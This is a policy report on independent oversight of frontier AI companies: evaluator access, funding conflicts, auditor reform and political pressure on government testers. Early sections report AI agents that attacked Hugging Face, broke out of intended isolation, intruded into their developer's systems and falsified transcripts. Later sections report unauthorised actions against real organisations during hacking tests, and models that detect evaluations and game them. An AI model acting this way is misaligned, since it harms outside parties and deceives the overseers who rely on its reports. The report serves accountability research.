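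OpenAI set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13. It and the investigators agreed on seven questions to examine, including what instructions the agents had received, how they reasoned, and whether they tried to conceal their actions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as July 7 to 13, which is accurate in practice because nearly all the transcripts date from July 7 or later. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the scope and terms. METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

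The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. With much help from AI, they read more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the main model behind the incident, which OpenAI had deactivated, or search the company's systems themselves.

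Wijk and colleagues concluded that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be motivated mainly by wanting to learn how an automated test would score them. OpenAI's first public explanation was that they wanted to steal the test's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts, though only on a small scale.

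The agreement did not cover some of the most important questions. The team did not assess whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, how it arose in training, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate. It also did not study the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's systems. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, thinks the intrusion is probably more important for understanding how serious the incident was, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

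METR had recently proposed a deeper kind of investigation, in which outsiders could run the models involved and analyse the training data. Its risk report in May documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, which gave it reason to think such investigations would be needed often. At OpenAI, the investigators could use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, but not the main one, and their work did not cover the models' training.

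The team had too many records to read by hand in the time available, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol itself to analyse them. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, said the AI analysis was "very credulous" about the agents' own reasoning. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators noticed no lies from their AI assistant but were not confident they would have caught one. OpenAI says it has since slowed some research and strengthened its monitoring, but under their agreement, the investigators could not judge whether those measures are enough.

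### From access to evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) concerns how to get useful results from the access that companies have promised evaluators. The visits to OpenAI show that access can still leave evaluators with incomplete evidence. For the first two visits, the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. Such a search can easily miss agents that contributed in other ways.

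For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. To check how complete the collection was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the messages. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said it took them until the last day to understand how the agents had organised themselves. OpenAI had originally invited them for two days, and a report written then would have been just as independent but much less accurate.

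Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, separate access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine the first two into three levels:

- **AL1:** evaluators can send the model requests and read its answers, with minimal information about how the company built it. This might be enough for a minor update.
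- **AL2:** evaluators can also see some of the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities behind its choice of words, and receive substantial information. This might suit a model with a large jump in ability.
- **AL3:** evaluators have full access to the model's inner workings, can train it further, and receive comprehensive information. This might suit cases where the decision to release depends on the result.

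More access mainly reduces the risk of missing a dangerous ability. For instance, an evaluator without details of the company's own tests may repeat them and miss the same things. The Hugging Face investigation doesn't fit any of the three levels, because the team had unusually rich information about the agents but could not use the main model. A report is more informative if it lists the three parts separately than if it gives a single label.

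Time is often the main constraint on evaluators. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and UK AISI each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute changed its name in 2025, describes what testing fits into such periods. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. Tests that involve tailored attacks and some expert work take another week or two. The deepest studies, including trials with human volunteers, can take several weeks. A worrying result at one stage triggers the next, so if a quick test misses a dangerous ability, the deeper test that might have found it may never start.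 SecureBio's four days with Astra would have covered only the first stage.

Companies have reason to be careful about giving evaluators access, because evaluators may fail to keep it secure. In August 2026, METR (2026) disclosed that someone had stolen a key to a partner company's AI models from a researcher's personal computing account. METR noticed a large rise in usage unrelated to any evaluation, cancelled the researcher's access and told the company. It found no compromise beyond the stolen key. Charnock and colleagues think technical and legal precautions, such as temporary accounts that expire automatically, could probably keep such risks manageable.

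### How well do tests predict behaviour in real use?

Even with full access and enough time, an evaluator sees only how a model behaves in a test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative about other settings. UK AISI considered the science too young for an evaluation to certify a system as safe, and the evaluators who spoke to NPR in autumn 2026 were not much more confident. Mallen still thinks the tests provide fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat on a task, they are not doing so for a long-term goal beyond it.

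Test results are harder to interpret when a model recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.5 showed clear signs of suspecting an alignment test in 22.1% of samples, compared with 11.7% for an early version of GPT-5.3 Codex. In one experiment, Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly on purpose. The model did well anyway, but in 52% of those samples it indicated that it might be in a test, so the result may not carry over to ordinary work. According to the trade publication Forkast, METR concluded that it had no robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities, because of the tactics the model had used in the tests.

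Evaluators can also misjudge their own tests. On July 28, UK AISI, one of the best-funded testing teams in the world, noticed unusual data transfers from its systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise, an agent had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that its testers had given the agents open internet access and turned off some safety filters to find out what they could do. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the actions were more severe than the institute had anticipated.

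Companies have an advantage in predicting how their models will behave in everyday use because they hold records of past conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had the new model write the final reply in each, and counted how often the replies broke OpenAI's rules. When it tested the method on GPT-5.5, the simulated rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of about 1.2, with larger errors for rarer problems. The method works better for frequent failures in chat than for rare failures by agents, and outside evaluators could repeat it only if companies gave them access to users' conversations.

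## Can AI companies influence the reviewers through money and access?

An AI company holds most of the evidence about its own models, including training records, logs of internal use and its staff's knowledge of what went wrong. Unless the law requires access, an outside reviewer needs the company's permission to see any of it. The company can therefore influence a review by choosing the reviewer, paying for the work, limiting what the reviewer sees, and deciding afterwards whether to invite the same people back. It can do this without bribing anyone or asking for a false result.

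Companies often have good reasons for these decisions, such as protecting trade secrets. But reviewers know that the companies make them, and may soften a report without being asked.

### How influence works without bribery

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California State Assembly member behind the state's new laws on AI auditors, says evaluators have told her they worry about losing access to AI companies. She told Jefferson Public Radio that they say, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." She wants to know what evaluators leave out of their reports to keep their access and contracts. Her account is second-hand and doesn't identify a report that anyone changed, but evaluators had reason to be honest with her because she was writing the rules for their profession.

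AI companies can put pressure on reviewers even without paying them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University quoted by CNBC (2026), thinks an auditor has to consider whether clients will stop hiring it after an unfavourable report. A non-profit that charges nothing could instead lose access to the next model.

OpenAI kept many of these decisions for itself in its agreements of November 2026. It chose the four organisations, and Mother Jones reports that in many cases it also approves each member of their teams. METR had asked to analyse incidents inside the company, such as the attack on Hugging Face, but the agreed work covers one training run. According to Zvi, Transluce hopes to carry out a follow-up in early 2027 with broader access, including information on how test results affect decisions to release a model. Transluce could lose that opportunity if its first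 report annoys OpenAI, although nothing suggests that it will hold back criticism.

A reviewer's owners could also make money by selling it to an AI company. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, another of the four, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. The prospect of a sale that large could influence a small company's owners far more than a fee for a few months' work. Non-profits such as METR have no owners who could profit from a sale.

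A company can also influence how the public receives a finding. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix the problems they find before publication. This delay is sensible when a published flaw would help attackers, but it also lets the company announce a problem and its solution on the same day, which makes the problem look less serious.

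These terms can improve. When METR's staff tested GPT-4 and an early Claude model, they worked under confidentiality agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what they found. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* insists that nobody should call those tests audits. METR's team at Anthropic can now publish without permission. According to UA.News, it can also publicly describe what kind of material Anthropic removes and say whether it thinks the removal was justified.

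Anthropic compares this arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors at the largest banks. The comparison leaves out that bank inspectors get their authority from the regulator, so a bank cannot dismiss them after a bad report. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

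Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigators from METR and Redwood Research.

The three said OpenAI's reasons were pretexts. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Balesni in the exit call that it no longer trusted someone who spoke so much to outside safety organisations. Balesni denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Korbak said OpenAI objected to "the way I communicated with METR" but gave no details and put nothing in writing. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak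 said talking to METR was part of the job, and suspected that the real reason for the firing was months of warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. OpenAI's stated reason for firing Wang was that she had accessed an executive's email. She replied that she had once needed access to the inbox for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI said that all three had more than once broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns, and that it strongly agreed with the recommendations in the letter the three had sent to its safety leadership, including the request to keep working with outside evaluators. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

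The public evidence does not settle which account is right. OpenAI has not published the details of the alleged violations, and it may have legal reasons not to. But the effect on future reviews depends partly on what the remaining employees believe. Those who think that talking to METR might end their careers will say less, even if OpenAI dismissed the three for proper reasons. Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes the request in their letter that OpenAI set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

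The rules that followed in November still give OpenAI much of the control. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo Research's team, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, but that is unlikely to reassure an employee with a complaint about management. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

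### What happened when Gujarat changed how it paid auditors

These cases make influence plausible but do not measure it. The best causal evidence comes from a two-year experiment involving factories in Gujarat, India, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required its most polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. At the plants in the study, a private auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor. The average price was about 24,000 rupees, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors probably skipped some measurements.

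The system already had safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. An audit firm could not inspect the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

The researchers took 473 plants and placed about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

- **Assignment:** the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
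- **Central payment:** a common fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained.
- **Repeat checks:** engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Pay for accuracy:** in the second year, the fund paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

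Near the end of the second year, the engineers also checked plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare the two groups. Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The new rules cut that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

The readings for airborne particles show that auditors had been reporting levels just under the limit, which let a plant pass without looking suspiciously clean. The table gives the share of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

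| | Auditors' readings | Repeat checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

If every auditor had reported honestly, the two columns would be about the same. The new rules removed much, but not all, of the difference.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, including 15 in the second year. These firms reported more violations at plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

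About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary around their average). Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern, since honest reports led plants to clean up where they faced a serious penalty. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in over 70% of cases. For readings up to one and a half times the limit, it did so in fewer than 10%.

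The experiment tested the new rules as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Paying auditors for accuracy was the only rule that started at a separate time. Reported pollution jumped when it began, which suggests that it helped, but the researchers had not randomly assigned it separately from the other rules. The experiment also lasted only two years, and with more time the people making the repeat checks might have begun to collude with the auditors.

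### Would Gujarat's rules work for AI?

Duflo and colleagues believe that every market for outside audits has the same conflict of interest, but they caution that their results may not apply to other sectors. Frontier AI lacks several of the conditions that made the new rules workable.

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the study, with more capacity than the experiment needed. In AI, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, found few organisations able to carry out rigorous and secure assessments. If only one evaluator can do a certain kind of review, a random draw will always pick it. Evaluators also need time to learn how a company works, as the investigators of the Hugging Face incident discovered. For complex audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year, though these would give the auditor and the company more time to grow close.

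The repeat checks depended on an agreed measure. Two engineers who sample the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar numbers. The Frontier Model Forum notes that there are no technical standards for testing frontier models, and that assessors often design their studies differently. A second team could repeat an automated hacking test on the same version of a model and compare the scores. It would have much more trouble checking METR's opinion that agents could plausibly start a rogue deployment, because two competent teams might read the same records differently. Paying evaluators for accuracy could then reward them for agreeing with whoever checks their work.

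A partial substitute is to test evaluators with planted faults. In theoretical work by Rahman (2012), which Duflo and colleagues cite, a supervisor secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. A regulator could similarly train a model with a hidden fault, or insert an invented incident into a set of logs, and record which evaluators report it. This would test both skill and honesty, but only on faults that somebody already knows how to plant.

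Gujarat's audits were also compulsory, and the regulator could close a plant. Even so, about three in ten plants in the study submitted no report in a given year, and the results suggest that under the old rules the dirtiest plants were especially likely not to submit one. An American AI company can refuse an outside review without breaking any federal law. The Gujarat results are therefore less encouraging for a voluntary system, because the companies with the most to hide have the strongest reason to refuse.

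The misconduct might also differ. Gujarat's auditors reported false numbers, and no one has shown that METR or Apollo Research has done anything similar. An AI evaluator under pressure would more likely accept a narrow question or describe a worrying result mildly, and repeating the measurement would catch neither. Paying evaluators centrally and having an outside body assign them seem the easiest parts to transfer, since they address the conflict of interest without requiring agreement on how to measure danger.

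### What the credit-rating agencies got wrong

Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation in Washington, compares AI auditing with bond rating before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled home loans into bonds and paid agencies to rate how likely the bonds were to pay out, and they could shop around for the rating they wanted. Investors relied on these ratings, and many highly rated bonds lost most of their value when borrowers stopped paying.

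Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite help separate bias from honest error. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one credit rating agency's ratings of complex bonds backed by pools of debt. The staff who monitored existing ratings judged them more accurately than the staff on the business side, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. At least some people at the agency could therefore have produced better ratings. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. Neither study was an experiment, but both are consistent with what happened in Gujarat.

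The reforms that followed still let the seller of a bond choose who would rate it. In 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the rating agencies to require payment upfront for their ratings. Congress later restricted the other services that agencies could sell to the companies they rated.

The comparison with AI is limited because AI companies have less need to shop for a lenient evaluator than bond sellers did. Many investors would not buy a bond without a rating, but an AI company can release a model without any outside verdict. That would change if the law required a favourable verdict before release and let companies choose who gave it. Andrew Freedman heads Fathom, a policy non-profit that helped draft the FRONTIER Act's provisions on private verifiers. He told CNBC that without government oversight, verifiers who depend on AI companies for revenue could "start rubber-stamping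 stuff".

Rating agencies also earned large fees from their clients, while METR refuses payment. The agencies' mistakes eventually became visible, because a bond either pays out or defaults. If an evaluator calls the risk of a catastrophe low and no catastrophe follows, the judgement may have been right, or everyone may have been lucky. Bad ratings went uncorrected for years even with a clear record of defaults, and AI evaluators will get much less feedback of that kind.

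### Government reviewers face some of the same pressure

The company under review does not pay a government tester's salary, but it could still influence the tester through career prospects and access to information.

AI companies often want to hire the same people who can test frontier models. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI before joining the US testing office, and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Such people have knowledge that a reviewer badly needs, but some may also own shares in the companies they left. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that people who leave AI companies usually have to wait before they can sell their stock, so they may have to judge a company whose success would make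 them richer.

Movement in the other direction is harder to manage. Koivula and Tlaie warn that assessors may later take jobs at the companies they assessed, as some regulators have done in other industries. An assessor who hopes for such a job has a reason to avoid making enemies at the company, even without an offer. This risk is inferred from other industries and has been measured much less well than the conduct of Gujarat's auditors.

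A waiting period before a reviewer can join a company would reduce the temptation. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include "cool off periods" and disclosure of conflicts. But a long waiting period could drive away the few specialists a government office might recruit, particularly if the office already pays less than industry.

Government testers also rely on companies for information. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with both offices as voluntary. In July 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as the American office was then called, got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. The testers learned how the system worked and later found two flaws that could have let an attacker take over the computers it was using. They first thought the flaws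 were harmless, then combined them with another technique in an attack that worked about half the time. The access led to an improvement in security, but OpenAI could have refused to grant it, and the public account of the work comes from OpenAI.

Anthropic did not let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, which shows that a company can exclude even a well-funded government institute. No public evidence connects the decision to anything UK AISI had found. Still, an institute that wants to test the next model has the same reason to be tactful that private evaluators described to Bauer-Kahan.

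A government can pass a law that requires companies to give its reviewers access. The European Commission can now demand access to frontier models, so its testers do not have to stay on good terms with a company to get it. They still need to know what to ask for, and the company's engineers will usually know more than they do about which records matter.

### A common fund for assessments

Koivula and Tlaie propose that the leading AI companies pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They put that spending at $19 billion to $100 billion a year for top companies in mid-2025, which would make each contribution about $10 million to $50 million. Two contributions at the upper end would exceed the $71 million that donors recently committed to METR.

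An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would set standards for assessors and limit how long each could work with the same company. Assessors would also have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

The plan copies outside selection and central payment from the Gujarat experiment. But the researchers in Gujarat raised the money themselves, so the plants did not finance the common fund. If a few AI companies supply most of an assessment fund, they can threaten to reduce their contributions together. An evaluator would then have little to fear from offending one company, but might still worry about offending the whole industry. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI companies, to provide the initial funding, which would give the industry influence while others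 were still writing the rules. A compulsory levy would be safer, because companies could not withhold it after a bad report.

Gujarat's experience also suggests that rotating assessors may have limited value. The state already limited how long an audit firm could work for one plant, yet false reports were common. Rotation doesn't make auditors independent if each new one also wants the company's approval.

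### A federal clearinghouse

In September 2026, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh proposed a stronger version of central selection in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*. A federal clearinghouse would accredit private auditors, assign them to companies that opted in, and oversee their work. Those companies would pay fees to support the system.

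They prefer this to testing by a federal agency because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of such agencies. The clearinghouse would leave technical judgements to private auditors under government supervision. It would also bring in new auditors by giving them a steady income, which a market dominated by a few donors and AI companies does not provide.

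The clearinghouse would take the choice of auditor away from the company, which addresses the problem Siegel Singh sees in bond ratings. But it is opt-in, so a company that dislikes the auditor it expects to get could stay out unless customers, insurers or the law gave it a reason to join. And if political pressure can weaken other federal agencies, it could also weaken the office that accredits and assigns the auditors.

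Accreditation will not do much without further checks. Gujarat certified its auditors, and many of them still filed false reports. The clearinghouse would need to recheck some of the accredited evaluators' work, and it would again be difficult to find a measure that both sides accept. Siegel Singh has suggested that evaluators share their results so that others can judge the quality. This would be cheaper than repeating every test, but confidential evidence would limit how much they could share. In *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem*, the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency that advises on technology policy, instead wants the government to build its own capacity to test AI systems, so that it can make sure independent auditors do their job properly.

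### Refusing the companies' money

METR relies on donations to avoid this influence, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* confirms that it also refuses payment for its assessments, so an AI company cannot punish a harsh report by cancelling a contract.

Independence of this kind is expensive. METR needs staff who understand how AI companies train their models and build their safeguards, and Beth Barnes has written that it competes directly with those companies to hire them. Business Standard reports that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised. Smaller evaluators without wealthy donors may have to charge for their work. Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable to support a whole profession.

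A reviewer's donors can have a financial interest in the companies it reviews. In September 2026, the writer Kevin Bass alleged that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic helps finance foundations that support METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* described the claim without verifying it. Moskovitz replied that the shares belong entirely to a foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, one of the funders Bass named, said the shares had not literally gone to that organisation. Bass's allegation does not show that any donor changed one of METR's findings, but it does raise a fair question about whether rules written for AI companies and their employees should also cover people and foundations with large shareholdings.

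Free use of a company's models is a smaller form of dependence. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 worth. A common fund could pay the normal price for this use, so that evaluators wouldn't owe the company a favour or have to raise more money themselves.

Personal ties are harder to remove. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks accountants in the same position might have to withdraw from an audit. METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports.

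The research group Epoch AI does some work for AI companies and discloses its clients. Its *Support us* page lists model evaluations for xAI in 2025 and a small pilot for Anthropic in 2024. Readers can use this list to see which of Epoch's findings to check most carefully, though disclosure does not remove the incentive to please a client.

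## Can politics or a shared outlook bias the reviewers?

A reviewer who takes no money from AI companies can still be biased. Politicians can replace the head of a government office, stop the office from publishing, or ignore what it finds. Specialist evaluators face less of that pressure, but if most of them come from the same small circle, they may look for the same dangers and interpret unclear evidence in the same way. In 2026, political interference became a problem at CAISSI, the US government's testing office, and critics accused METR and similar groups of sharing too narrow an outlook.

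### What happened to CAISSI in 2026

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the office, but Burns held the job for only four days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department said it had decided to go in another direction. The trade publication MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that officials removed Burns after the White House realised the new director had worked for Anthropic. The administration had recently fought with that company over a Pentagon contract. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts that Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

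Chris Fall, who ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, took over in late April. In May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It gave no explanation, according to Transformer, whose main funder is the grant-maker Coefficient Giving.

In June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, describes this as a pause while the government put the June 2 executive order into effect. The officials worried that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. That is a fair reason to keep some details secret, but the pause covered the public reports as a whole. In the *CAISI Letter* (2026), Republican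 Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to allow publication "to the extent possible". He noted that CAISI's published tests had exposed security flaws in Chinese models that American businesses might otherwise have adopted.

Fall resigned in July. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that Arvind Raman, who directs CAISSI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), would also act as head of CAISSI. In August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) wrote to the department about the missing leader and asked why the office had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

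The White House then became more directly involved with CAISSI. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press, in the story ABC News carried, that the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. CAISSI still had no permanent head and was still not publishing. An informal arrangement is hard to check from outside because there is no public document listing what staff must clear with the White House.

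None of this shows that anyone changed a test result. The public record is about who leads the office and what it may publish. But with publication halted, outsiders can't compare the office's results with other evaluators' findings, which makes an altered result much harder to detect.

### Who decided to restrict Anthropic's models

The June export restrictions on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 began with a phone call between Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and White House officials. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, in Fable 5 soon after its release on June 9, and that Amazon told Anthropic. Jassy mentioned the problem on the June 11 call, which was about something else, and the officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's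 frontier models.

The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the flaw or withdraw the models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then sent a letter requiring government approval before any foreign national could use them. Anthropic could not effectively check its users' nationality, so it shut the models off for everyone. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Lutnick acted at Trump's direction and told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that taking the models offline was the goal.

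Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) points out that Bessent does not oversee AI testing. Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles, former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Fall reportedly received a briefing on the models' abilities, but neither the briefing nor CAISSI's testing seems to have mattered much. Transformer also found that CAISSI played only a minor part in the decisions to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

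The public technical case for the order was weak. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. By Anthropic's account, the technique was to ask Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, which turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find. Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI and private testers had helped attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the flaw, but independent cybersecurity experts also told the administration that other leading models had the same weakness.

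The administration's side is harder to assess because most of it comes from unnamed officials. One told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it saw that the issue needed attention. Officials were already unhappy that Anthropic had given Mythos to a foreign telecommunications company they suspected of ties to China, and the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. The jailbreak may therefore have prompted the order without being the main reason for it. Laboratory tests of Fable's safeguards could not have settled whether Anthropic was choosing its customers carefully enough.

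Personal relations also played a part. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an administration official accuses Anthropic of having taken "the wrong fork" at every turn, while the company insists that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. A person familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that the dispute might end with a change in the company's attitude, which a test can't measure.

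Technical reviewers had more influence over when the models came back. CAISI and the NSA judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate, so the company had to make more. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes how Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. After various agency heads approved the changes, the remaining restrictions ended and the models returned on July 1. The published reason was still broader than safety. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

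### The case for moving CAISSI closer to the White House

What happened in June can also be used to argue for closer ties. CAISI had the technical staff, but people elsewhere made the decision. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed why CAISI's leaders should be closer to where the administration makes its AI decisions. Supporters quoted by the Associated Press think the change could give the office more prominence and perhaps more money.

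Britain offers some support for this view. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director from September 2025 had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. According to Transformer, UK AISI has more influence across government than CAISSI, though neither has direct regulatory powers. UK AISI also publishes much of its work, so a government evaluator can have influence and still speak publicly. Ministers still affect what it studies. In 2025 they ruled out a focus on bias and freedom of speech.

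The promise of money is less certain, because Congress sets CAISSI's regular budget. The White House could ask for more, but a larger budget would not protect a director whose findings embarrassed the White House. Critics told the Associated Press that they fear officials will alter or tone down findings in deference to the technology industry. Political control would then serve the companies under review, even if none of them had pressured the testers.

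It is useful for testers to be close to decision-makers if they can brief the president's advisers directly and still publish their findings. The American arrangement has so far brought CAISSI's leaders closer to decision-makers but kept its assessments from the public.

### What legal protections could do

No law sets out CAISSI's duties, so an administration can change them without asking Congress. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in late June, would write the office's role into law. It would also commission a study of whether to move CAISSI out of NIST, perhaps making it a separate agency within the Commerce Department. Transformer argues that a law would help insulate the office from politics and attract staff. Such a law would make CAISSI harder to abolish quietly, but a president could still replace the director. Unless the law said otherwise, neither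 companies nor cabinet secretaries would have to act on the office's findings.

Some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, State or War, because the Commerce Department's mission to promote growth can conflict with safety. Each department has useful expertise, but their secretaries also answer to the president, so the move would do little to reduce political control.

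The traditional American protection was a commission whose members served fixed terms and whom the president could dismiss only for a stated cause. The FTC, for example, had five members with seven-year terms. In March 2025, Trump dismissed its two Democrats because their service did not fit his priorities, without alleging the "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office" that the law required. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the legal limit itself was unconstitutional, because the president must be able to remove at will people who exercise the president's power.

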